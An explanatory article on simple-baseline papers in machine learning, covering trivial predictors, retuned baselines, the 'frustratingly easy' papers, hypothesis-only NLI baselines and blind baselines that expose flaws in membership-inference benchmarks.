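# Simple-baseline papers in machine learning and AI safety

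## What is a simple-baseline paper, and what can it show?

A baseline is a method that researchers run to help them interpret a new method's score. A score of 80% on a test is impressive if earlier methods reached 60%, but not if a program that always gives the same answer reaches 85%. A simple-baseline paper is one whose main contribution is such a comparison, in which its authors report that a method that is trivial, old or needs little computation is competitive with the elaborate methods published in their field. Researchers have written such papers about natural language processing since the 2000s, and more recently about AI safety problems such as removing unwanted knowledge from a language model.

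Simple-baseline papers matter because most new methods get attention by scoring higher than older ones. A higher score is good evidence for the new method only if the older ones were tested fairly.

### Benchmarks, tuning and guessing

A model learns from training data, a set of examples that usually come with the right answers. Researchers then score it on test data, examples not used in training. A benchmark is a public contest based on this procedure. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists its four components: a problem to solve, a standard dataset with a fixed split into training and test portions, a metric that turns a model's answers into a number, and a public ranking. In the MNIST benchmark, for example, the problem is to identify handwritten digits and the metric is accuracy, the share of digits identified correctly. The best methods now reach about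 99.87%.

A benchmark score estimates how well a model would do on new examples of the same kind, if the test examples are numerous and independent of one another and of the model. Broader claims, such as that the model can classify images in general or understand what it reads, need further assumptions about what the test measures. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat these assumptions as conditions of construct validity, a term from psychological testing.

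Most methods also have hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training starts, such as the learning rate (the size of each correction to the model) or the length of training. Hyperparameter tuning means trying several settings and comparing the results on held-out data, ideally a third portion separate from the test data. Tuning can change a method's score substantially.

The simplest baseline is a trivial predictor, a rule that ignores the individual input. It may always give the most common answer in the training data, or the average value. *The Dutch Draw* (2022) calls such a rule a "dummy classifier". Some metrics already include a comparison with a trivial predictor. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) used R², on which 0 means that a model does no better than predicting the training average for everybody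 and 1 means perfect prediction. With other metrics, researchers must report the trivial predictor's score separately, and often they have not. *NIPS - Not Even Wrong?* (Király, Mateen and Sonabend, 2018) reviewed 121 papers from the 2017 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that 91% gave no result for an uninformed guess.

Accuracy is a poor metric for detectors of rare things. If one message in a hundred is fraudulent, a program that never raises an alarm is 99% accurate. Researchers therefore often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the detector scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 50%, and a perfect detector gets 100%. Researchers can compute the AUROC without choosing a threshold for raising the alarm. However, a high AUROC can be misleading when positives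 are very rare, because even a low false-alarm rate may then produce far more false alarms than true ones.

### How it differs from its neighbours

*Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (Ellington, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways a new method should be tested: against versions of itself that lack a component, against a simpler class of model, and against the best existing models of similar complexity. A simple-baseline paper is concerned only with the comparison against a simpler class of model.

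An ablation removes parts of a new method in order to attribute the method's performance to "its major components" (*AblationBench*, 2025). A simple baseline is usually a separate method, but the two can coincide if removing enough parts leaves a method that people already used.

A replication tests whether a published result can be obtained again. Usage varies, but *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020) reserves "reproducible" for a result that can be obtained again with the same data and analysis, and "replicable" for one that can be obtained again with different data. In a simple-baseline paper, researchers add a competitor that the original comparison left out, so they may accept every published number and still reject the interpretation.

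A simple-baseline paper tests whether elaborate methods are worth the added complexity, so a near tie between them and a simple method is a result in itself. When researchers invent a new method that happens to be simple, they want to show that it beats existing methods, and a near tie would disappoint them.

### Founding and corrective baselines

Some simple-baseline papers start a line of research. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed detecting mistakes and unfamiliar inputs using the maximum softmax probability, which is the probability a classifier gives its top class. They also defined standard tasks and metrics, presented a second method that beat their baseline on some of the tasks, and hoped that others would improve on it further. A founding baseline like this refutes little because it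 has few rivals yet, but it makes later progress measurable.

A corrective baseline is published after many papers have reported gains from new methods. By 2017 the long short-term memory network (LSTM), a 1997 design for processing text and other sequences step by step, had fallen behind newer architectures in published rankings. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) used the same automatic tuner on the LSTM and two of its rivals. The main test was predicting the next word in the Penn Treebank, a small collection of text. The metric was perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among, so lower is better.

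| Architecture | Earlier published perplexity (parameters) | After retuning (24 million parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 (28 million) | 58.3 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 (24 million) | 62.2 |
| Design found by automated search | 64.0 (25 million) | 59.7 |

After retuning, the LSTM, the oldest of the three designs, moved from last place to first. Melis and colleagues still judged the three architectures to be closely matched, rather than concluding that the LSTM was better. They thought the highway network gained least from retuning because its inventors had already tuned it heavily while developing it.

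A corrective baseline carries a heavier burden of proof than a founding one. A weak founding baseline does little harm because later work will overtake it. Researchers who publish a corrective baseline are criticizing other people's work, so they have to show that they treated the criticized methods at least as well as their own.

### Four conclusions from a strong baseline

When a simple method matches an elaborate one, the original comparison may have gone wrong in several ways. For example, the elaborate method's added components may not have caused the gain. In multi-agent debate, several copies of a language model answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own over a few rounds, and a vote usually decides the final answer. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) tested the vote without the debate. A single copy of a small Qwen model averaged 72.1% accuracy over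 seven benchmarks, while five copies averaged 73.8% with the best form of debate and 76.9% with a plain majority vote.

Voting's higher average on the Qwen model comes from one benchmark of arithmetic problems, where it scored 99% and that form of debate scored 76%. Across the other six benchmarks, voting averaged 73.2% and debate 73.4%. The Qwen results therefore don't show that voting is better, but they do support the weaker claim that debate added almost nothing to the vote. On a Llama model, voting led by a couple of points. Choi and colleagues also offered a mathematical model to explain why debate might not help. In it, each copy adds its neighbours' answers to a running tally. Those answers are as likely to be right as the tally already implies, so the expected belief in the right answer never changes. The model counts answers but ignores the arguments that come with them, and supporters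 of debate would expect the benefit to come from those arguments.

This case is persuasive because voting is debate with zero rounds, so the comparison is also an ablation. A baseline from outside the method would not have isolated the effect of debate. Ablation has limits, and *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) calls it neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a method. Still, it is hard to defend a claim that a component contributes nothing without removing it and keeping everything else the same.

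Another possibility is that the older method had been badly tuned. Smerity, in *Backing off towards simplicity*, blames incentives: researchers optimise their own model, fear that equal work on the baseline will shrink their contribution, and copy the baseline's score from an earlier paper. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, found a large example in language-model training. AdamW is the standard optimizer (the rule that adjusts a model's parameters during training), and several papers had claimed that their optimizers trained models 1.4 to 2 times faster. Wen and colleagues showed that changing only the learning rate in a widely copied recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast. When they tuned every optimizer carefully, the best alternatives were about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models with 0.1 billion parameters and 1.1 times as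 fast on models with 1.2 billion.

To show that an earlier comparison was badly tuned, researchers have to tune both methods with comparable effort. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) lists nine groups of settings that a fair AdamW baseline should cover, and warns that reusing AdamW's settings for a new optimizer can be unfair to the new optimizer. Researchers also have to measure how much results vary by chance. Melis and colleagues retrained their best models from different random starting points and decided that a perplexity gap of 1.0 was enough to count as real. Even then, the finding is about past comparisons and does not rule out a better method. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) reports a newer optimizer that keeps a 20–30% speedup over AdamW in the setting that Wen and colleagues used.

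A simple method may also score well because the benchmark does not require the ability it is meant to measure. Lipton and Steinhardt describe a reading-comprehension task built from news articles. An analysis found that 73% of the questions could be answered from a single sentence and only 2% required several. Simpler neural networks and linear classifiers beat the complicated architectures built for the task. A simple method's high score is a reason to suspect this flaw but does not confirm it, because the method might have the ability. Better evidence comes from a blind baseline, which is a method denied the information the task is supposed to require, or from a new version of the test in which the shortcut no longer leads to the right answer.

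A tie can also mean that the data contain little for any method to find. Cantrell and colleagues used surveys that began at birth to predict 484 outcomes in the lives of American fifteen-year-olds and their families. They trained up to 15,160 models per outcome, but even for the most predictable outcomes, this procedure did little better than a very simple one. Freiesleben and Zezulka, writing about an earlier contest on the same survey, point out that before concluding that lives are unpredictable, one would have to rule out a small sample and missing variables as explanations.

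Finally, the methods being compared may have had different information. In the blog post *the myth of strong baseline* (2014), the language researcher Hal Daumé recalls presenting a new technique at MIT in 2005. Regina Barzilay asked whether any of the baselines had access to the same information as the technique. None had, so the new source of data could have produced the whole improvement. Researchers can separate the two effects by giving the old method the new data and the new method only the old data. Daumé concedes that this is sometimes impossible, because the data may be unusable without the technique. In that case, researchers can credit the improvement only to the combination.

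### A worked example

Suppose half the questions in a yes-or-no benchmark have the answer yes. The trivial predictor scores 50, the published baseline scores 65, and a proposed method scores 80, so the reported gain is 15 points. If someone then runs a new simple baseline that scores 78, the gain shrinks to 2 points.

The recovered share expresses the same result as a fraction of the distance from guessing to the proposed method:

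recovered share = (baseline score − trivial score) / (proposed method's score − trivial score)

Here it is (78 − 50) / (80 − 50) = 28/30, or 93%. The published baseline had recovered only 15/30, or 50%. A value of 0 means that the baseline is no better than guessing, 1 means that it equals the proposed method, and anything above 1 means that it beats the proposed method. The formula also works for metrics on which lower is better, because the numerator and denominator both change sign. Ellington and colleagues call this quantity "simple baseline strength" and used it to compare 36 scientific prediction tasks with different metrics. Research on weak-to-strong generalization, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels, uses a measure of the same form. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) calls it the "performance gap recovered". It uses the weak model's score in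 place of the trivial one, and the score of a strong model trained on correct labels in place of the proposed method's.

The fraction can mislead because it depends on the choice of floor. Measuring from 0 instead of 50 would give 78/80, or 97.5%. The fraction also treats all points as equal. If the proposed method scored 99 and the simple baseline 98, the fraction measured from 50 would be 98%, yet the baseline would make twice as many mistakes. Finally, the fraction doesn't account for sampling error. On a test of 1,000 questions, a score of 80 has a standard error of more than one point, so the remaining 2-point lead might be due to chance.

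More importantly, all four conclusions fit the scores of 50, 65, 78 and 80 equally well. Only further experiments could separate them:

| Possible conclusion | Further experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The added machinery did not cause the gain | Remove it from the proposed method and change nothing else | The score stays near 80 |
| The older method had been badly tuned | Tune the published baseline as thoroughly as the proposed method | The score rises from 65 to nearly 80 |
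| The benchmark does not require the ability | Hide the essential part of each question from a model | The score stays well above 50 |
| The rivals had different information | Give the published baseline the same data as the proposed method | The score rises from 65 to nearly 80 |

Real comparisons seldom isolate the effect of tuning. *When Tabular Foundation Models Transfer Across Modalities* (2026) proposes a pipeline that scored about 0.97 on a set of sound recordings. An early version of the analysis compared it with an untuned linear model, which scored 0.55. A tuned model built from decision trees then scored about 0.90, which cut the pipeline's lead from 42 points to 7. Because the second baseline was both better tuned and a different type of model, we can't tell from these scores how much of the change came from tuning.

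A single explanation may also account for only part of a gain. *Tabular Foundation Models vs Tuned Gradient Boosting for Telecom Churn* (2026) revisited a reported advantage of a newer model over gradient-boosted trees, an older method, on a dataset of online shoppers. The newer model led by 6.1 points with default settings and by 4.0 points after tuning, so neglected tuning explained about a third of the gap.

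## Where did the "frustratingly easy" papers come from?

The phrase "frustratingly easy" comes from the title of a 2007 paper about adapting language software to new kinds of text. Researchers had been reporting surprisingly good results from simple methods since at least the early 1990s, when the usual task was to classify things such as patients, mushrooms or chess positions.

### One attribute, one straight line

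A decision tree is a flowchart of questions about an example's attributes that ends in a predicted class. Holte (1993), in *Very Simple Classification Rules Perform Well on Most Commonly Used Datasets*, tested rules that use only one attribute. His program, 1R, first divides any numerical attributes into intervals. It then makes one rule for each attribute. The rule predicts, for each value of the attribute, the most common class among the training examples with that value. 1R keeps the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on the training data.

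Holte compared 1R with C4, a leading decision-tree program, on 16 datasets. He trained both programs on a random two-thirds of each dataset, tested them on the rest, and averaged the results of 25 repetitions. 1R was 5.7 points less accurate on average, or 3.1 points without the two datasets on chess endgames and soybean diseases. Always guessing the most common class would have averaged about 60% accuracy, while 1R averaged 80% and C4 86%. 1R therefore achieved about 78% of C4's improvement over guessing the most common class.

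Some of the near ties occurred because there was little to learn. On a set of breast-cancer records, guessing the most common class gave 70.3% accuracy, 1R gave 68.7% and C4 gave 72.0%. Holte also considered whether his datasets were unrealistically easy. Among those whose construction he could trace, he concluded that only the chess and soybean sets had attributes tailored to learning programs, and 1R did worst on those two.

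Holte recommended a "simplicity first" approach, in which researchers start with simple rules and add complexity only if it makes the rules more accurate. He did not advise abandoning decision trees. *In Defense of C4.5* (Elomaa, 1994) argued in response that the small difference in accuracy was still significant, and questioned whether the datasets were representative. In *Elaboration on Two Points* (2006), Holte recalled that his result had caused a stir because nobody had suspected that the first level of a tree could account for so much of its accuracy. In his newer figures for 15 datasets, the first question in a tree raised accuracy by an average of 16.6 points over guessing, and the second added 5.4 points. On four of the datasets, though, the second question helped more than the first.

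Holte was contributing to a debate about *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* (Hand, 2006). Hand, a statistician, argued that researchers had exaggerated the practical benefits of newer classifiers. For ten randomly selected datasets, he compared the lowest error rate he could find in the literature with that of linear discriminant analysis, a method from 1936. With two classes, this method computes a weighted sum of an example's measurements and compares it with a threshold. The recovered share was at least about 85% on every dataset and above 90% on seven of the ten. He explained in his *Rejoinder* (2006) that he had used other experts' results so that critics couldn't blame his own lack of skill with the elaborate methods.

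Friedman (2006), in *Comment*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. On a dataset of image segments, guessing is wrong 76% of the time, the linear method 8.3% and the best method 1.4%. The linear method recovers 91% of the best method's improvement over guessing, but it makes nearly six times as many mistakes. On more than half the datasets, its error rate was at least 45% higher than the best method's. Friedman pointed out that if a program for reading postal codes makes twice as many mistakes, the post office pays twice as much to deal with misdirected mail.

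Hand accepted that the ratio of error rates might suit a stable problem such as postal codes, but he doubted that small differences would last when the population changes. As an example, he trained a tree and a linear classifier on early customers for a British bank's two-year loans, then applied both to later ones. The tree was better at first, but its lead had begun to fade by about the 40,000th customer. That was roughly when the bank would have known how the training loans had turned out, and so could have started using either classifier.

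Loans from one bank are weak evidence about classifiers in general. Friedman thought that such changes were less common in science and engineering, and noted that most modern methods can be set to fit the training data less closely. The two men agreed on most of the facts, and their disagreement about progress was about which measure of error matters in a given application.

### Three copies of every feature

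A change in the data between training and use is also a common problem in language processing. A researcher may have a large collection of labelled newspaper text (the source domain) but only a small labelled sample of the text that matters (the target domain). Domain adaptation means using the source data to do better on the target. *Frustratingly Easy Domain Adaptation* (Daumé, 2007) proposed a way to do this with ten lines of code that run before training.

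A feature is a number that describes an input, such as 1 if the word is "the" and 0 if it is not. Daumé made three versions of every feature: a general one, a source one and a target one. If x is the original list of features and 0 is an equally long list of zeros, the inputs become:

source input: x → (x, x, 0)

target input: x → (x, 0, x)

An ordinary learning algorithm then trains on both sets together. Daumé illustrated this with the task of labelling parts of speech, using the *Wall Street Journal* as the source and reviews of computer hardware as the target. The word "the" is a determiner in both. The word "monitor" is more likely to be a verb in the newspaper and a noun in the reviews. With these two words as the only features, the original list has two entries and the new one has six:

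| | General "the" | General "monitor" | Source "the" | Source "monitor" | Target "the" | Target "monitor" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input: "monitor" in the newspaper | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Input: "monitor" in a review | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Weights for "determiner" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weights for "verb" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Weights for "noun" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

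The model scores a label by multiplying each feature by the label's weight for that feature and adding up the results. In the newspaper, "monitor" scores 1 as a verb and 0 as a noun, and in a review the scores are reversed. The weight for "the" is on the general version, so what the model learns about it from the newspaper also applies to the reviews. Training determines how much to share between domains for each feature.

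Daumé compared feature copying with seven alternatives on 20 tests. These are the error rates, in percent, for four of the tests:

| Method | Names in broadcast news | Parts of speech in biomedical abstracts | Capital letters in speech-recognition output | Phrases in one section (M) of the Brown corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source data only | 4.98 | 12.02 | 10.29 | 3.57 |
| Target data only | 2.37 | 4.15 | 3.82 | 6.59 |
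| Both, pooled | 2.29 | 5.43 | 3.67 | 3.14 |
| Both, pooled with less weight on source examples | 2.23 | 4.15 | 3.45 | 3.11 |
| Source model's prediction as an extra feature | 2.11 | 4.14 | 3.46 | 3.15 |
| Blend of the source and target models' predictions | 2.21 | 3.95 | 3.44 | 3.31 |
| Target model with weights pulled towards the source model's | 2.06 | 3.99 | 3.35 | 4.08 |
| Feature copying | 1.98 | 3.61 | 3.37 | 4.89 |

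Daumé ranked feature copying first on 12 of the 20 tests. On two of the 12, including the capital-letters test, another method had a slightly lower error rate, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The other eight tests each used one section of the Brown corpus, a collection of American prose, as the target. Simply pooling the data beat feature copying on all eight, and source data alone beat target data alone. Daumé suggested that the domains were too similar for separate features to help, which is plausible because the source data for each section included the other Brown sections. When he treated the whole Brown corpus as one target, target data alone beat source data alone, and feature copying came first again with an error rate of 4.65%. Users can therefore check whether feature copying is likely to help by training one model on each domain and seeing whether the target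 model is better. The check isn't perfect, since on one test of recognizing names the source model was better and feature copying still tied for first.

Daumé was proposing a method, so his paper is not strictly a simple-baseline paper. But he described the first six alternatives as the obvious approaches, and called them "surprisingly difficult to beat". He knew of only two published methods that had beaten them, and only on a handful of datasets. One was the seventh alternative, and the other was an elaborate model that he and a colleague had published the year before, which took about ten times as long to train. He ran that model too and found it roughly as good as the best of the other methods on most tests, and better than feature copying on the Brown sections. His ten lines of code for feature copying could therefore usually replace the more complicated model. Five of the seven alternatives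 learned from both datasets, so the comparison also meets Barzilay's 2005 objection about unequal information.

### Word pairs and averaged vectors

The next papers were more critical of their field. By 2012, researchers in sentiment analysis, which includes deciding whether a review is favourable, were building models around the grammatical structure of sentences. Some had argued that word-count methods could not handle very short texts. The phrase "not an inhumane monster", for example, is positive but consists of negative words.

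Wang and Manning (2012), in *Baselines and Bigrams*, showed that the word-count baselines in such comparisons were weaker than they needed to be. They added bigrams, which are pairs of neighbouring words, so that "not good" becomes a separate feature. They also scaled each feature by how much more common it is in favourable training reviews than in unfavourable ones, measured as the logarithm of the ratio of the two frequencies. They then trained an ordinary linear classifier.

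*Baselines and Bigrams* tested linear classifiers on 50,000 film reviews. A classifier using single words scored 87.0%. Adding bigrams (pairs of adjacent words) raised this to 89.2%, and also weighting the features by naive Bayes log-count ratios raised it to 91.2%. The best earlier result in the paper's comparison was 89.2%. On single-sentence reviews, where structure should matter most, the paper's method scored 79.4%, compared with 77.7% for a neural network that was pretrained on Wikipedia and combined words step by step. An older method scored slightly higher than the paper's on a set of 2,000 longer reviews. Wang later noted on the paper's project page that at least two more papers from 2012 had reported results on these datasets that were no better than those of a linear classifier with bigrams.

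Attention then moved to word vectors. A word vector is a list of numbers, often 300 of them, that a program learns from a large collection of text, so that words with similar uses get similar lists. To represent a whole sentence, many researchers trained neural networks that read the word vectors in order. Arora, Liang and Ma (2017), in *A Simple but Tough-to-Beat Baseline for Sentence Embeddings*, averaged the vectors instead, after giving each word w the weight

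a / (a + p(w))

where p(w) is the word's frequency and a is a constant. If a is 0.001, a word that makes up 5% of all text gets a weight of about 0.02, and a word that occurs once in 100,000 words gets a weight of about 0.99. Arora and colleagues then found the main direction that the sentence vectors have in common and removed it from each of them. On tests of judging how similar two sentences are in meaning, the weighting improved results by about 10% to 30%, and the method beat trained networks that read words in order, including LSTMs.

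Averaging word vectors ignores word order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" get identical vectors. The high scores therefore suggest that word order mattered little on those tests. *Baseline Needs More Love* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2018) studied the role of word order directly, using 17 datasets. It combined the word vectors in a text by simple pooling, which takes either the average or the largest value of each entry across the words. In sorting Yahoo questions by topic, using both kinds of pooling together gave 73.53% accuracy, compared with 73.43% for a 29-layer convolutional network.

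Shen and colleagues also trained an LSTM on texts with the words in random order, and tested it on normal texts:

| Task | LSTM trained on normal text | LSTM trained on shuffled text |
|---|---|---|
| Topics of Yahoo questions | 72.78% | 72.89% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 78.02% | 77.68% |
| Favourable or unfavourable Yelp reviews | 95.11% | 93.49% |

Shuffling made almost no difference on the first two tasks, so the LSTM was gaining little from word order there. On the Yelp reviews, shuffling lowered the LSTM's accuracy by 1.6 points, leaving it close to the 93.76% that pooling achieved. When Shen and colleagues averaged over short runs of neighbouring words before taking the largest values, pooling reached 95.81%. The shuffling experiment is stronger evidence than the tie on Yahoo questions because it changes only the word order.

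The same table also shows a weakness in the main comparison. For the Yahoo task, Shen and colleagues copied an LSTM score of 70.84% from an earlier paper, giving pooling a lead of 2.7 points. Their own LSTM scored 72.78%, which would cut the lead to less than a point. So researchers who defend simple methods can also understate how well rival methods perform by reusing old numbers.

Pooling did worse on short texts. On the one-sentence film reviews that Wang and Manning had used, it scored 78.2%, below their bigram method's 79.4%. Wang and Manning were right that the complexity of earlier models was not justified on this dataset, but within two years, in 2014, a convolutional network had reached 81.5%.

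### How the title spread

Daumé's method needs labelled examples from the target domain. Sun, Feng and Saenko (2015), in *Return of Frustratingly Easy Domain Adaptation*, borrowed his title for a method that needs only unlabelled ones, and tested it mainly on recognizing objects in images. Suppose a program has learned from shopping-site photographs and must now recognize objects in webcam pictures. A table called a covariance matrix records how the features of a set of images vary together, and it differs between these two sets. The method, called CORAL, removes the correlations among the source features and then gives them the target's correlations. An ordinary classifier then trains on the transformed features. The transformation takes four lines of MATLAB code and, on one typical pair of datasets, less than a minute on a laptop.

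Sun and colleagues reported results better than or comparable to those of several deep networks designed for the same problem, which need retraining and much tuning. This is evidence that the networks' extra complexity added little on these tests. But Sun and colleagues were mainly promoting a new method, as Daumé had been. Wang and Manning, and Shen and colleagues, were mainly correcting a field, since their criticism would stand even if their methods had only tied with the elaborate ones. Arora and colleagues fall in between, because they offered their method as a baseline but also presented a new weighting formula and a theory of why it works. Readers therefore can't tell from words like "easy", "simple" or "baseline" in a title whether a paper is mainly promoting a method or correcting a field.

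These words can also exaggerate how simple a method is. Daumé acknowledged that his few lines of code relied on learning algorithms that others had developed over decades. CORAL gets some of its best results from features computed by a large neural network that someone else had trained. Shen and colleagues counted 61,000 parameters in their pooling model for Yahoo questions, compared with 1.8 million in an LSTM. Both counts leave out the word vectors, which add 300 numbers for every word in the vocabulary.

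## What does it mean when a method that ignores the model or the question scores well?

A blind baseline is a method that researchers run without something the task should require, such as half of the question or the model under investigation. Shen and colleagues, for example, hid word order from a network by shuffling its training texts. If a blind baseline still does much better than guessing, a high score on the test is no longer good evidence of the ability the test is meant to measure.

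A blind method can support this argument even if it scores below the best elaborate method. Suppose guessing gives 50%, a blind method 70% and an elaborate method 80%. At least 20 of the 30 points above guessing can be earned without the missing information, and a better blind method might earn more. The elaborate method may have earned all 30 points in the intended way, but its score can't show that. Researchers have used the same reasoning against tests of unlearning that a keyword filter can pass, and against tests of sparse autoencoders (networks that break a model's activations into simpler components) on which random components do well.

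### Half of the question

The best-known early examples come from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. To build the Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset (SNLI), researchers showed paid workers a photo caption, called the premise. The workers wrote three sentences, called hypotheses: one definitely true given the caption, one that might be true, and one definitely false. For the premise "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave the hypotheses "There are animals outdoors", "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and "The pets are sitting on a couch". A program that sees only a hypothesis should correctly guess which of the three kinds it is about a third of the time.

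Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained an off-the-shelf classifier on the words and word pairs in the hypotheses alone. They tested it on SNLI and on MultiNLI, a similar dataset with more varied texts:

| Test set | Always the commonest label | Hypothesis only | Best of three full models |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% | 86.5% |
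| MultiNLI, same genres as training | 35.4% | 53.9% | 77.0% |
| MultiNLI, new genres | 35.2% | 52.3% | 76.5% |

The blind classifier's recovered share on SNLI was 63%. It succeeded because the workers took shortcuts. They often contradicted a caption by adding a word like "nobody" or writing that somebody was sleeping. When they had to write a sentence that might be true, they often added a purpose or a cause, which also made the sentence longer. The words "animal" and "outdoors" were among the strongest signs of a true hypothesis, perhaps because the example in the instructions used them.

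Gururangan and colleagues then split the SNLI test set by whether the blind classifier had been right. The best full model scored 93.4% on the examples the classifier got right and 72.7% on the rest. They concluded that such models rely heavily on clues in the hypothesis. But a model that used only the blind classifier's clues would have failed on nearly all the remaining examples, so the 72.7% also suggests that the full model was learning something from the premise.

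Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran a similar test on ten datasets. Their network, which was given only the hypothesis, clearly beat always guessing the most common label on six of them, including SNLI, where it scored 69.0%. On another of the six, it scored 86.6%, while the best published method that used both sentences scored 80.6%. On the remaining four, it did no better than guessing the most common label, so the problem depends on how researchers build the dataset.

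Poliak and colleagues also pointed out that a blind method can succeed for acceptable reasons. Someone who reads "Humans typically have 23 pairs of chromosomes" may know that it is true without seeing a premise, and that knowledge is arguably part of understanding language. When a blind method scores well, researchers therefore need to check which clues it used.

Replacing the paid workers with language models does not remove the clues. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that classifiers given only the hypothesis also did well when language models wrote the hypotheses. A classifier trained on one model's hypotheses did much better on other models' hypotheses than on SNLI, which suggests that different models leave similar clues.

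### Was this text in the training data?

Membership inference means working out whether a particular text was in a model's training data. Writers might use it to show that a company trained a model on their books, and researchers might use it to check whether a model was trained on a benchmark's questions. The methods are called attacks because the subject began as a concern about privacy. Most of them rely on models' tendency to predict a text better after training on it. For example, an attack called Min-K% averages the log probabilities of the words to which the model gave the lowest probabilities. If the average is high, the attack classifies the text as training data.

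To test an attack, researchers need members and non-members that are otherwise alike. With a small model, they can train on a random part of a dataset and keep the rest as non-members. Companies that train large models often don't disclose their data and rarely set aside a random portion, so researchers used dates to separate the two groups. In the WikiMIA test set, members are Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017, and non-members are pages from after the start of 2023. If a model was trained between those dates, its training data probably includes the first group and can't include the second.

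However, the two groups also differ in content. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) showed that they are easy to separate without using any model. The paper's simplest method extracts every date in a text and classifies the text as a member if the latest date is before 2023. On WikiMIA, this rule found 52.3% of the members while wrongly flagging 5% of the non-members. The best published attack found 43.2% at the same false-alarm rate. A classifier that counts words, trained on four-fifths of the texts and tested on the rest, found 94.7%.

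Das and colleagues repeated the comparison on seven more test sets, sometimes using a third method that searches for short phrases found mostly in members. In this table, "found at 1%" means the percentage of members found while wrongly flagging 1% of non-members:

| Test set | Metric | Guessing | Best published attack | Blind method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Found at 5% | 5 | 43.2 | 94.7 |
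| BookMIA (excerpts from books) | AUROC | 50 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| Temporal Wiki | AUROC | 50 | 79.6 | 79.9 |
| Temporal arXiv (scientific papers) | AUROC | 50 | 74.5 | 75.3 |
| arXiv, all earlier papers against one month | Found at 1% | 1 | 5.9 | 10.6 |
| arXiv, one month against the next | Found at 1% | 1 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| LAION-MI (image captions) | Found at 1% | 1 | 2.5 | 8.9 |
| Gutenberg (old books) | Found at 1% | 1 | 18.8 | 55.1 |

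Some of these test sets were built with care but still contained clues to membership. For Gutenberg, researchers chose members and non-members first published between 1850 and 1910. But the non-members were added to the Project Gutenberg website later, after it changed details such as the ending of its links from .htm to .html. For LAION-MI, researchers translated foreign captions into English as non-members, then selected captions that were hard for a classifier to tell apart. The translation program never produced certain characters, so a caption containing one of them was almost certainly a member.

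The blind methods' wins are less impressive than they look in the table. The word-count and phrase methods learned from labelled members and non-members, which many published attacks don't use. Researchers created two of the test sets, Temporal Wiki and Temporal arXiv, to demonstrate the effect of a time gap. When Das and colleagues split BookMIA so that no author appeared in both the training and test portions, the blind AUROC fell to 80.3%, below the best attack. On Gutenberg, their method found 16.6% of members from the text of the books alone, slightly fewer than the best attack found.

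These objections matter for deciding which method is better, but not for deciding whether the tests are sound. Even 16.6% is far above the 1% that guessing would achieve. Any attack whose score varies with a text's date or format would also have done well on these tests, whether or not it detected anything about the training data. The blind method found very little only when the test compared one month's papers with the next month's.

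### Repairing the tests

Das and colleagues recommended testing attacks only on models whose developers had split the data at random before training. One example is Pythia, a family of open models trained on the Pile, a text collection with an official test portion. If the developers filtered the training portion, researchers have to filter the non-members the same way.

Many researchers kept using the old kind of test. EMNLP, a leading conference on language processing, gave its 2024 best paper award to a paper that tested its attack on patents from different periods. In *Reassessing EMNLP 2024's Best Paper*, Maini and Suri (2024) concluded that the method did not hold up. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) acknowledges the time gap in WikiMIA but still includes results on it, because few other tests exist for models with secret training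 data.

Random splits can also go wrong. The developers of some Pythia models removed duplicates from the training portion of the Pile but not from the test portion, which made the two portions different. The MIMIR test set is meant to avoid this problem by removing non-members that overlap with the training data. However, *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that a word-count classifier reached an AUROC of up to 86% on some of MIMIR's splits.

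Wang and colleagues found a way to get a random split after training. Developers shuffle the training data before they start, and some publish the order and save copies of the model during training. For any such copy, the texts already used to train it are members and the texts still to come are non-members. On such a split, four blind classifiers got AUROCs between 49.0% and 50.5%. Six published attacks on five Pythia models, with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, got between 48.7% and 51.3%, and none was significantly better than guessing. The standard errors were about 1.3 points, so a real advantage of two or three points could have gone unnoticed.

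*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) used OLMo 2, a family of models with fully public training data. For nine kinds of text, it chose members that matched the non-members in word frequencies and, where possible, in date and quality. A blind word-count classifier then scored between 48% and 52% on each kind, while the best attacks had an average AUROC of 68%. The classifier's result doesn't rule out subtler differences, since the captions in LAION-MI had also been hard to tell apart on average.

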